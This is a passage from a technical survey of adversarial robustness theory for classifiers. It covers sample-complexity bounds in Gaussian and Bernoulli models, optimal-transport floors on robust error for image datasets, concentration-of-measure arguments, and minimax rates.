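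In the last row the robust error is $\bar\Phi(15)$, which is below $10^{-50}$, and no classifier can do better at this radius. The attack therefore causes almost no unavoidable error, and the 53% is all estimation error. Three more training examples remove almost all of it. Someone who saw only the classifier learned from one example might instead blame the attacker's strength, because that classifier mislabels about one clean input in 23,000 but more than half of the attacked ones.

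The gap is even wider at $r=0.5$, where the classifier learned from one example fails on more than 99.9% of attacked inputs while the best classifier still almost never fails.

About 42% of the weights learned from one example have the wrong sign, so the attack pushes those coordinates further toward the true class. For a member of class $+1$, the attack lowers 58% of the coordinates by 0.25 and raises the other 42% by 0.25, so the average coordinate drops only from 1 to about 0.96. The attacked example is still deep inside its own class, but the learned boundary puts it on the wrong side.

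The amount of data needed also depends on prior knowledge of $\mu$. If all coordinates of $\mu$ are known to be equal, but their common value is unknown, the learner can average the 10,000 coordinates of a single example, which estimates that value to within about 0.05, and give every coordinate the same weight. One example is then enough for practically perfect robustness.

### How the required number grows

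When the noise in the weights is large, $\|w\|_1$ is roughly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma d/\sqrt n$ if all coordinates of $\mu$ are 1. The attack penalty stays below $\langle w,\mu\rangle\approx d$ only if

$$n>\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,r^2\sigma^2.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.99, so the robust error is close to one half at $n=1$. For the standard error to be low, the argument of $\bar\Phi$ must be large. This argument is roughly $\sqrt{nd}/\sigma^2$, so $n$ must be well above $\sigma^4/d$.

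The dimension $d$ appears only in the requirement for standard accuracy, so adding coordinates doesn't by itself make robust learning harder in this model. It does let a classifier stay accurate on clean inputs with more noise per coordinate, because errors average out over more coordinates. If $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$, about the most noise that still allows accurate learning from one example, robust learning needs about $r^2\sqrt d$ examples.

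Schmidt and colleagues formalize this in three theorems, all with $\mu$ of length $\sqrt d$. The constants $c$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ don't depend on $d$.

- If $\sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$, a classifier learned from one example has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability (Theorem 4).
- If $\sigma\le c_1d^{1/4}$, averaging $n\ge c_2r^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability, for any radius from $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ to $\tfrac14$. At smaller radii one example is enough (Theorem 5).
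- If $\sigma=c_1d^{1/4}$ and the coordinates of $\mu$ are independent standard Gaussian draws, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$ when $n\le c_3r^2\sqrt d/\log d$ (Theorem 6).

No theorem about all learners could prove an error above one half, because a classifier that always predicts $+1$ is wrong on only half of the examples, attacked or not. The second and third results differ by a factor of $\log d$, so they nearly settle how the required number of examples grows. Other researchers later showed that, in this model, not all of the extra examples need labels.

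Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, a set of lecture notes, give a quick way to see the $\sqrt d$. They multiply out $\langle\mu+\text{noise},\,x+\delta\rangle$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, and compare the sizes of the four products. The useful product $\langle\mu,x\rangle$ is about $d$. The dangerous one is the noise times the perturbation, which can reach about $r\,d\cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, and it falls below $d$ once $n$ exceeds $r^2\sqrt d$. (They put the product of $\mu$ and $\delta$ at $r\sqrt d$. It is $rd$ when every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1, but for small $r$ this doesn't change the conclusion.)

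The constants in the theorems are very conservative. The proof of Theorem 5 requires $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and $n\ge 64r^2\sqrt d$. For $d=10{,}000$ and $r=0.25$, this means at least 400 examples and a noise level of at most 0.31, but by the exact formula, four examples are enough even at a noise level of 5. The theorems therefore describe how the required number of examples grows with $d$, but are a poor guide to how many a given problem needs.

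### Why every learner fails

Theorem 6 proves that no learner can do better than averaged weights, even if it is nonlinear and has unlimited computing power. The proof works by analyzing what the training sample reveals about $\mu$.

Let the coordinates of $\mu$ be independent standard Gaussian draws, and let $\bar z=\frac1n\sum y_ix_i$ be the average from before. Given the sample, by Bayes' rule, $\mu$ is again Gaussian, with mean

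$$m=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

and variance $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n)$ in each coordinate. This is everything the sample tells anyone about $\mu$. A fresh example from class $+1$ is $\mu$ plus new noise, so from the learner's point of view it comes from a Gaussian cloud centred on $m$. An example from class $-1$ comes from a cloud of the same shape centred on $-m$.

If no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $r$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every input in class $+1$ and add $m$ to every input in class $-1$. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero. Any classifier now labels the same fraction of each class $+1$, so its error rates on the two classes add up to 1. Because the classes are equally common, the overall error is one half.

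It remains to find how often $m$ is small enough. Averaged over all possible $\mu$ and all samples, $m$ has the same distribution as $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}\,v$, where $v$ is a list of $d$ standard Gaussian variables. The expected robust error of any learner is therefore at least

$$\frac12\,\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le r\right].$$

The largest of $d$ Gaussian variables is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ in size, which is where the logarithm in Theorem 6 comes from.

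For the example with 10,000 coordinates, this bound is practically zero even at $n=1$, so it doesn't rule out a learner that does better than averaging. With $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=d^{1/4}/2$, as in the example, the bound at $n=1$ is still practically zero at a million coordinates but reaches about 28% at three million. A classifier built from the true $\mu$ would have practically no robust error at three million coordinates, so the 28% comes entirely from the lack of data.

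The bound is also an average over all possible values of $\mu$, so every learner does badly on some means. A learner may still do well on a particular mean, as with the learner built on the assumption that all coordinates are equal.

### Shifting the class mean

The attack in this proof uses one vector for each class, computed from the training sample. It doesn't depend on the classifier or the individual input, and the same vectors work against every learner. Schmidt and colleagues compare this to the way adversarial examples made for one neural network often work against another.

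This attack moves all members of a class together, so it is the class-wide shift described earlier, with the mean of class $+1$ moving from $\mu$ to $\mu-m$. The lower bound therefore also holds when nobody tampers with individual inputs but the class means at test time differ from those in training by up to $r$ per coordinate. A learner with too few examples can't guarantee low error under such a shift, even though someone who knew $\mu$ could easily tell the shifted classes apart.

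A pointwise attacker can always apply such a shift, so a classifier's robust error is never below its standard error on the shifted classes. Dan and colleagues show that these two errors are equal for the best robust classifier when the shift brings the classes as close together as possible. They also show that this classifier is the ordinary Bayes classifier for the shifted means. In the example, each coordinate of these means is 0.75 instead of 1, so the robust error is $\bar\Phi(0.75\cdot100/5)=\bar\Phi(15)$, as shown in the last row of the table.

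### Binary inputs and thresholding

Schmidt and colleagues wanted to know why researchers had made much more progress on MNIST's handwritten digits than on other images. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, and their second model, the Bernoulli model, imitates this by making every coordinate of an input $+1$ or $-1$. Class $+1$ has a fixed pattern $\theta$ of such values, and class $-1$ has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an example independently agrees with the pattern of its class with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$.

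If $\tau$ is at least of order $d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough for a standard error of 1%, just as in the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust. If $\tau=c_1d^{-1/4}$ and $r<3\tau$, their expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12-\gamma$ as long as

$$n\le c_2\,\frac{r^2\gamma^2d}{\log(d/\gamma)}.$$

This grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, but the radii of interest are about as small as $\tau$, so $r^2d$ is again of order $\sqrt d$.

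The problem disappears if the classifier first applies a nonlinear step, replacing each coordinate with $+1$ if it is at least zero and with $-1$ otherwise. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 can't alter any sign, so this thresholding recovers the original input exactly. The robust error therefore equals the standard error, and one example is enough for every $r<1$.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $\tau=0.1$, numbers similar to those in the Gaussian example. A linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights has a standard error of about 0.002%. For a typical test input, its weighted sum is about 400 in favour of the right label. Since all weights are $\pm1$, an attacker with $r=0.04$ can remove exactly 400, so the robust error is about one half. A linear classifier using the true pattern would have a weighted sum of about 2,000 and almost never fail at this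 radius. With thresholding, the classifier learned from one example keeps its error of 0.002% under this attack.

At larger radii, more data no longer helps linear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues prove that above $r=3\tau$, which is 0.3 here, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least $1/6$, even if the learner knows the pattern. Thresholding still works at these radii, so the remaining error comes from the restriction to linear classifiers rather than from the sample size or the attacker's power.

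They then tested thresholding on MNIST. They replaced the first layer of a small network with two fixed filters, $\max(0,x-a)$ and $\max(0,x-(1-a))$, applied to each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1. The first filter outputs zero for a black pixel even if an attacker has brightened it by up to $a$, and the second responds only to nearly white pixels. Networks with these filters reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer training images. With ordinary training, the filters alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for $r=0.1$.

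The original network could have learned these filters from data, and networks trained adversarially on MNIST tend to do so. Fixing them in advance only reduces what the network can represent, so the gain must come from information about the data that the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the same filters made no significant difference.

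### Rates for larger samples

Averaging works in the example because $\mu$ is also the best set of weights under attack, which isn't true in general. Dan and colleagues simulated a case with 50 coordinates, $\sigma=1$ and $r=0.1$, in which one coordinate of $\mu$ is large and the other 49 are exactly 0.1. An attacker can cancel the 49 small coordinates, so the best robust classifier ignores them. The averaging learner keeps using them however much data it has, because its weights converge to $\mu$.

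If the large coordinate is 1.1, the Bayes error is 9.6% and the optimal robust error is 15.9%, so the attack raises the lowest achievable error by 6.3 percentage points. The averaging learner's robust error converges to 19.9% as the sample grows. More data would not remove the remaining 4 points above the optimum, because the learner converges to the classifier that minimizes error without an attack rather than the one that minimizes robust error.

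Dan and colleagues give a learner that corrects this. It estimates the mean and the covariance from the sample, works out the shift within radius $r$ that brings the two estimated means closest together, and uses the Bayes weights for the shifted means. Let $S$ be the distance between the two true means after the attacker has moved them as close together as $r$ allows, measured in units of the noise. The optimal robust error is $\bar\Phi(S/2)$. As $n$ grows, the excess robust error of their learner is at most of order

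$$S\,e^{-S^2/8}\,\frac dn,$$

and no learner can do better than order $e^{-(1/8+o(1))S^2}\,d/n$ on all distributions with the same $S$, where the $o(1)$ becomes negligible when $S$ is large.

Without an attacker, the same rate holds with the original distance between the means in place of $S$. Robust learning in this model is therefore about as hard as ordinary learning with classes that are closer together. When $\sigma=1$, an attacker with Euclidean radius $r$ smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$ multiplies the exponential factor in the rate by $\exp(r\|\mu\|_2-r^2/2)$. With $\|\mu\|_2=3$ and $r=1$, this multiplier is about 12, so reaching the same excess error takes about 12 times as many examples. The multiplier stays small if $r$ is at most of order $1/\|\mu\|_2$, but it can grow exponentially with $d$ when the means are far apart and the radius is large.

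These rates apply when there are many more examples than coordinates, because the learner needs good estimates of the whole mean and covariance. For four examples with 10,000 coordinates each, Schmidt and colleagues' results apply instead.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study the range in between, where $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. The distance between the classes stays comparable to the noise, so the Bayes error doesn't vanish. They train a linear classifier adversarially. They find a sharp threshold for $n/d$ below which some linear classifier almost certainly has no robust errors on the training set, and above which almost certainly none does.

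For a mean of length 1 and noise $\sigma=1$, their formula puts the threshold at about 3.7 training examples per coordinate with no attacker, and about 1.5 against an attacker with a Euclidean radius of 0.5. At that radius the optimal robust error is $\bar\Phi(0.5)$, or 30.9%, of which 15.9 points are Bayes error and 15 come from the attack. With fewer than 1.5 examples per coordinate, a robust empirical risk minimizer over linear classifiers would have a robust error of zero on its training set and at least 30.9% on fresh examples. Most or all of that gap could remain even with the best possible classifier.

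Their theory also gives the exact standard and robust accuracy that adversarial training reaches in the limit, by reducing the problem to optimizing a few numbers. When the training set is robustly separable, training against a Euclidean attacker leaves standard accuracy unchanged. Such an attacker reduces every training example's distance from the boundary by the same $r$, whatever the boundary's direction, so the boundary with the widest margin stays the same. By contrast, training against an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $r$ changes the boundary and lowers standard accuracy.

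When the training set is larger than the threshold, training against a Euclidean attacker improves standard accuracy. As the assumed radius grows, training against the coordinatewise attacker first improves standard accuracy and then lowers it. A drop in standard accuracy after adversarial training therefore does not by itself show that robustness and accuracy conflict in the distribution itself.

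### Attacks that leave the true odds unchanged

A recent extension, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025), separates the attacker's effect from the learner's mistakes by considering only consistent perturbations, which change the model's prediction but not the score that determines the true label probabilities. The inputs come from a single Gaussian instead of the two-class mixture, and the score is a weighted sum $\langle w_\star,x\rangle$, so a consistent perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\langle w_\star,\delta\rangle=0$.

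If the model's weights $\hat w$ point in exactly the same direction as $w_\star$, no consistent attack can change a prediction. Otherwise, the attacker can use the part of $\hat w$ that is perpendicular to $w_\star$, which Vilucchio and colleagues write $\hat w_\perp$. For a Euclidean radius $r$, a consistent attack on $x$ exists exactly when

$$r\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\ge|\langle\hat w,x\rangle|.$$

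In high dimensions, even a small misalignment between the two weight vectors can make a classifier easy to attack. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, inputs have a typical length of 1, and the correlation between the weight vectors is 0.99. Their formula then implies that an attacker with $r=0.1$ can change the prediction on about 84% of inputs without altering the true label probabilities.

The same idea applies to the Gaussian mixture, where the odds of the two labels depend only on $\langle\mu,x\rangle$. When every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1, a consistent attacker's changes must therefore add up to zero. For an input from class $+1$, the attacker does best by lowering the half of the coordinates with the largest weights and raising the other half. With one training example and $r=0.25$, this reduces the weighted sum by about 9,974 (compared with 10,172 for the unrestricted attacker), and the resulting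 error is still 49.6%. So almost all of the attack's effect comes from the learner's mistakes rather than from making the input look more like the other class.

The restriction is stricter than keeping the label the same, since an attack could slightly change the score of an input far from the true boundary without changing its label. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the consistent robust error as a lower bound on the error from label-preserving attacks and the ordinary robust error as an upper bound. Misalignment can also result from a poor training method, so a consistent attack doesn't prove that the sample was too small.

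### From the model to photographs

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a hardness result for such a simple model makes adversarial examples in neural networks less surprising. They also argue that any richer family of distributions that can imitate the Gaussian model is at least as hard. This is a good argument against expecting high standard accuracy to bring robustness, but it provides much less information about any particular set of images.

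They name two reasons the lower bound could fail to hold for real images. The noise could be much smaller relative to the signal than in the model, and the number of examples needed for robustness falls as $\sigma^2$ falls. A learner could also have prior information that makes it work for the kind of means real images have, even if it fails on most others. Convolutional networks already build in some of this information, for example that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. The Bernoulli model also shows that two distributions that are equally easy for ordinary learning can differ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ in the data that robust learning needs.

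By construction, the model's optimal robust error is also close to zero at the radii in the theorems, so every failure there has to come from the learner. Nobody knows the optimal robust error for photographs as precisely, and the 53% in the worked example is not evidence about what causes the similar 54.2% that Mądry and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

Experiments that vary the number of pixels haven't settled the matter either. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same images at different resolutions. On one data set, the average squared perturbation in an untargeted attack fell from $6.67\times10^{-4}$ at resolution 64 to $4.32\times10^{-5}$ at resolution 400. The paper presents this and similar results as strong evidence that vulnerability grows with dimension, but leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the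 structure of real images or the networks themselves. In the Gaussian model, adding coordinates with the same signal and noise leaves the number of examples needed for robustness roughly unchanged, so the model would need another factor, such as noise that grows with resolution, to explain growing vulnerability.

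## The error an attacker causes even with unlimited data

Even a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution $P$ could misclassify attacked inputs, because some inputs from different classes lie so close together that the attacker can make them identical. The optimal robust error depends on how much of the distribution the attacker can merge in this way, and one can calculate this error without training a classifier.

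### Pairs that no classifier can get right

If an example from class 0 and an example from class 1 lie at most $2r$ apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, as in the threshold example, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. We call such a pair a conflict. If a set of examples contains $k$ conflicts, no two of which share an example, every classifier makes at least $k$ robust errors on the set.

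Suppose $r=1$, with class 0 examples at 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line and class 1 examples at 2.5, 6, 8.5 and 14. The example at 2.5 conflicts with the ones at 1, 2 and 3, and the example at 8.5 conflicts with the one at 10. Six of the eight examples take part in a conflict, but they form at most two conflicting pairs without using an example twice, so the argument guarantees only two errors. A classifier that predicts 0 up to 4.5, 1 from there to 8, 0 from there to 12 and 1 beyond makes exactly two. It misclassifies the examples at 2.5 and 8.5 and gets the other six right wherever the attacker moves them. The optimal robust error on this set is therefore $2/8$.

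The two counts are always equal. A classifier must accept an error on at least one example from every conflict. The balls around the remaining examples of different classes then don't overlap, so it can label each of those balls correctly. By the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory, the smallest set of examples that includes at least one from every conflict is the same size as the largest set of separate pairs.

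Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend this to arbitrary distributions. For two equally common classes with input distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, their theorem gives

$$\mathrm{err}_r^*=\frac12\Big(1-\inf_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|>2r\big]\Big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the couplings of $P_0$ and $P_1$, here the ways of pairing off the two classes. The infimum is an optimal transport cost in which a pair costs nothing if the attacker can merge it and 1 otherwise. At $r=0$ it equals the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the Bayes error. Pydi and Jog prove the same result more simply. In their example with class 1 at the point 0 and class 0 spread over the interval from 0 to 1, half of the pairs are within $1/2$ of each other, so at $r=1/4$ the formula gives the optimum of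 $1/4$ reported earlier.

For two Gaussian clouds, the best pairing applies the class-wide shift described earlier and matches the points that then coincide. This also gives an exact answer for small samples in Schmidt and colleagues' model, because a learner who has seen $n$ examples again faces two Gaussian clouds, centred on the estimates $m$ and $-m$. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, $\sigma=5$, $r=0.25$ and one training example, the lowest expected robust error any learner can achieve is about 14% if the coordinates of $\mu$ are standard Gaussian draws. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound is practically zero. The best learner ignores every coordinate whose estimated mean is within $r$ of zero, since the attacker can cancel it, and moves the others toward zero by $r$. Averaging gives an error of 53%, so a better learning rule would remove most of that error without more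 data.

### Floors for image data sets

To apply the formula to images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed all distances between them, marked the pairs at most $2r$ apart and ran a standard matching algorithm. No classifier can have a lower robust error on those images than the resulting value. They used classes 3 and 7 from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

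The floors were almost uninformative when the attacker could change each pixel by up to $r$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST floors stayed at zero at nearly every radius tested below 0.5. At 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the floor is one half. The CIFAR-10 floor rose above zero only after 0.2, more than six times the radius of $8/255$ at which Mądry and colleagues' network failed on 54.2% of test images. That network had to separate ten classes, but this calculation gives no evidence that the attacker made its failures unavoidable.

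The minimum possible error varied more when perturbations were measured by Euclidean distance. Bhagoji and colleagues compared this minimum with the error of networks trained against PGD. The networks' error stayed above the minimum, and the gap widened as the radius grew. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog made similar calculations for these data sets and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also found minimums above zero, so at some radii no classifier can be perfectly robust even on its own training images.

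With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of examples the attacker can merge is no longer enough to determine the lowest possible error. Randomness can also reduce the error, which it never does with two classes. Three examples from different classes, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, show both effects. At $r=0.55$ the attacker can merge any two of them but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap is right half the time on each example, whereas a classifier without randomness can protect only one of the three. At $r=0.6$ the attacker can move all three to the centre, and every classifier is wrong at least two thirds of the time.

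*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear program to compute the exact floor, the lowest error any classifier can achieve against the attacker. The method lists every group of examples from different classes that the attacker can turn into the same input. In each group, the probabilities of classifying the members correctly can add up to at most 1. The program maximizes the average of these probabilities under all such constraints, and the floor is one minus that maximum. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim derived a more general formula at about the same time, but Dai and colleagues note that its numerical solution only approximates the floor.

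The exact calculation was feasible only for three classes with 1,000 images each. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES had an error not much below 0.6 at a radius where the floor was near zero. Guessing among three classes would give 0.67. For all ten classes and the full training sets, Dai and colleagues bounded the floor from below using only groups of two, three or four images. At a Euclidean radius of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million mergeable groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the bound. At small radii, a separate upper bound was nearly equal to the lower one, so the floor is known to within a small margin there.

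They also looked up the best models with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction:

| Data set | Euclidean radius | Error of best certified model | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

A certified error counts every image for which the proof fails, so the true robust errors may be lower. The comparison with adversarially trained networks is more informative, because the network's error and the floor are both for the training images. If a network fails on images it was trained on and some classifier would get them right, a lack of examples isn't the cause. Dai and colleagues suggest that its architecture may be too limited or that the optimization may have failed. They tried larger networks, which helped a little at small radii and not at all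 at large ones.

### From a sample to the population

All of these floors are computed on finite sets of images, and on average they understate the optimal robust error under $P$. The best classifier under $P$ has a robust error on a random sample that averages $\mathrm{err}_r^*$. The floor for each sample is the lowest robust error any classifier achieves on that sample, so it cannot exceed the error of the best classifier under $P$ on the same sample. By similar reasoning, the average floor never falls as the sample grows.

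The shortfall can be very large. For the threshold at $1/2$ with $r=0.05$, the optimal robust error is 0.10. With a sample of two examples, the floor is above zero only if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold and within 0.1 of each other. This happens 1% of the time. Any classifier must then get at least one of the two examples wrong under attack, so the floor is 0.5 in those cases and 0.005 on average.

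In high dimensions, the floor computed from a sample may be far too low even with thousands of examples. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values (as many values as a CIFAR-10 image has) and a coin flip decides its label. Every classifier is then wrong half the time on fresh inputs, even without an attacker. But two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, and with 2,000 examples per class practically every pair is more than 70 apart, so the computed floor would be zero at every radius up to 35. Photograph labels are clearly not coin flips, but a floor of zero on a sample is still weak evidence that a robust classifier exists for fresh images. A floor well above zero is much better evidence of unavoidable error, provided the sample is random and large enough that chance plays little part.

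Enlarging the radius also gives an upper bound on the error. Suppose that, within each class, the sample can be moved onto the true distribution without moving any part of it further than $w$. A classifier that withstands the radius $r+w$ on the sample then withstands $r$ on fresh inputs just as often, so $\mathrm{err}_r^*$ is at most the lowest error achievable on the sample at $r+w$ (ignoring small differences in class frequencies). *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) uses a known result that $w$ shrinks like $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$ for $d>2$ when the inputs fill a bounded region. At $d=3{,}072$, halving $w$ would take roughly $2^{3072}$ times as many images. The bound could become useful only if photographs occupy a set with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels.

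### Concentration of measure

Another group of arguments avoids samples altogether and derives vulnerability from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose all inputs come from one Gaussian cloud with unit noise in every coordinate, and let $A$ be any set of inputs with probability $\bar\Phi(t)$. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the probability of landing within a Euclidean distance $r$ of $A$ is at least

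$$\bar\Phi(t-r).$$

Equality holds when $A$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and every other shape is easier to reach.

Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and suppose $A$ has probability 1%. Then $t=2.33$, and an attacker with $r=2.33$ can move half of all inputs into $A$. In 10,000 dimensions a typical input has length 100, so the attacker changes it by only about 2%. Reducing the standard error to one in a million raises the required radius only to 4.75. More training data would therefore add little robustness as long as some errors remained. But if the classifier makes no errors, the inequality gives no bound.

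Let $A$ instead be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, and suppose it has probability one half. At $r=2.33$, at least 99% of inputs are in $A$ or within reach of it, and at least 99% are in the set labeled 0 or within reach of that set. The attacker can therefore flip the prediction on at least 98% of inputs for any classifier that assigns the two labels equally often.

Three papers use this geometry to derive limits on classifiers, under different assumptions about the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (2018), by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, assumes that a smooth function generates images from a Gaussian vector, so that a small change to the vector makes only a small change to the image. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, assumes that inputs lie on a sphere or in a cube and that their classes are not packed too densely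 into a small part of the space. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2019), by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, assumes a classifier with some standard error and a space in which, as in the Gaussian cloud, most points lie close to any set that isn't tiny.

Bhagoji and colleagues point out that bounds derived from the standard error are trivial below a critical radius that depends on the space, and that they don't apply to a classifier with a standard error of zero. These bounds also depend on the errors of a particular classifier, so they don't isolate the error the attack causes. The transport formula applies to the best possible classifier at every radius. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines the two approaches by using the high-dimensional geometry of each class to bound the optimal robust error.

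Schmidt and colleagues object that limits on all classifiers would apply to humans too, and people seem to recognize slightly altered photographs without trouble. The proofs put no condition on how the classifier works, so if people really are robust at a given radius, at least one assumption about the data must be false for photographs at that radius. The most doubtful assumption is that a class isn't densely packed, since photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. The worked example from the previous section shows how much this matters. Each of its two clouds is as concentrated as the single cloud above, but each centre is 20 noise units from the boundary, so the optimal robust error is practically zero.

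One weakness of the objection is that the evidence for human robustness comes mostly from ordinary viewing. Nobody can run PGD on a person's visual system, so the worst perturbation for a human viewer is unknown.

### A rate in $n$ and a rate in $r$

Zhang, Peng and Yang ask how small the robust error can be for a broad class of distributions when the learner has $n$ examples. Their analysis falls between an exact formula for a known distribution and limits that assume a special geometry. They place three conditions on the distribution.

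- **Smoothness $\beta$.** The probability $\eta(x)$ of label 1 can't change too abruptly. For $\beta\le1$, moving the input by a distance $s$ changes $\eta$ by at most a constant times $s^\beta$. Larger values of $\beta$ require derivatives.
- **Margin exponent $\alpha$.** Ambiguous inputs are rare: the probability that $\eta(X)$ is within $t$ of $1/2$ is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$.
- **Density.** The inputs fill the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, with a density that is bounded above and stays away from zero.

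Take the learner that does best against the worst distribution in the class. If $\eta$ is equally smooth in every direction, its expected robust error exceeds the Bayes error by an amount of order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\psi(r).$$

The attack term $\psi(r)$ is of order $r$ when $\alpha\beta$ is at least 1, with an extra factor of $\log(e/r)$ if $\alpha\beta$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is above 1. When $\alpha\beta$ is below 1, the attack term is larger, of order $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$. The result holds for combinations of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $d$ that allow $\eta$ to cross $1/2$ inside the cube. The term in $n$ is the known rate for classification without an attacker, and the term in $r$ is the order of the attack-induced error for the worst distribution in the class. Extra smoothness of $\eta$ in some directions can make the term in $n$ shrink faster, but the term in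 $r$ depends only on the roughest direction.

With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $d=2$, the sum is of order $n^{-1/2}+r$, where $n^{-1/2}$ is the statistical term and $r$ is the attack term. If $r=0.01$, the two terms are equal near $n=10{,}000$, up to constants. With 100 examples, the statistical term is about 0.1, ten times the attack term. With a million, it is about 0.001, a tenth of the attack term, so more examples would barely reduce the total.

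One distribution of this kind has $\eta(x)=x_1$ and inputs spread evenly over the unit square. The same classifier is best with or without an attacker, and it predicts 1 where $x_1\ge1/2$. Its standard error is $1/4$ and its robust error is $(1/2+r)^2$, so the attack adds $r+r^2$ to the error, or 0.0101 at $r=0.01$.

The balance between the statistical term and the attack term depends strongly on dimension. With $d=10$ and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the statistical term is $n^{-1/6}$ and reaches 0.01 only at about $10^{12}$ examples. At any realistic sample size, the number of examples is then the main limit on the guarantee for the worst distribution, even though only the attack term would remain with unlimited data.

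The proof that no learner can improve on the term in $r$ depends on a choice that Zhang and colleagues call erase or retain. The choice arises on a short stretch of inputs where $\eta$ is above $1/2$ in one part and below it in another. Each part has width $h$, and $\eta$ differs from $1/2$ by about $h^\beta$ in both.

If a classifier gives the whole stretch one label, it is wrong more often than necessary on a part of width $h$, which adds about $h\cdot h^\beta=h^{\beta+1}$ to the error. If it uses both labels, the stretch contains a boundary, and the attacker can flip the prediction for inputs within $r$ of it, which adds about $r$. The added error is therefore at least the smaller of the two amounts, up to a constant.

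The worst distribution has many such stretches, with $h$ near $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$ so that both options add the same error. The margin condition limits the number of stretches to about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$, because $\eta$ is close to $1/2$ on all of them. Multiplying this number by $r$ gives the attack term when $\alpha\beta<1$. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $r=0.01$, each stretch is about 0.1 wide and the attack term is $r^{3/4}\approx0.032$. With $\alpha=1$, the number of stretches no longer grows as $r$ shrinks, and the attack term is of order $r$.

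The learner that attains these rates makes the same choice when it sets the size of its cells. With equal smoothness in all directions, the best cell width is of order $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ or $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, whichever is larger. For $\beta=1$ and $r=0.01$, the cells never get narrower than about 0.1, however many examples there are. Finer cells would recover more detail, but under attack the boundaries of that detail would add more error than the detail removes.

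A learner tuned for ordinary accuracy would keep shrinking its cells. Zhang and colleagues prove that, over a range of radii, no learner can attain the best rate for both ordinary and robust error. With $d=1$, $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $r=n^{-1/2}$, the best robust rate is $n^{-3/8}$, but a learner that attains the best ordinary rate can reach a robust rate of only $n^{-1/3}$. The two robust rates differ by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, which is modest, about 1.8 at a million examples.

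These rates are for the worst distribution in the class. If a wide gap separates the classes, as in the Gaussian model, the attack-induced error can be practically zero at radii where $\psi(r)$ is not.

### How the best boundary moves

The rates give the size of the error but not the shape of the best robust classifier. Morris and colleagues compare the region where this classifier predicts 1 with the region where the Bayes classifier does. Within a bounded part of the space, they measure the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Their main assumption is that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

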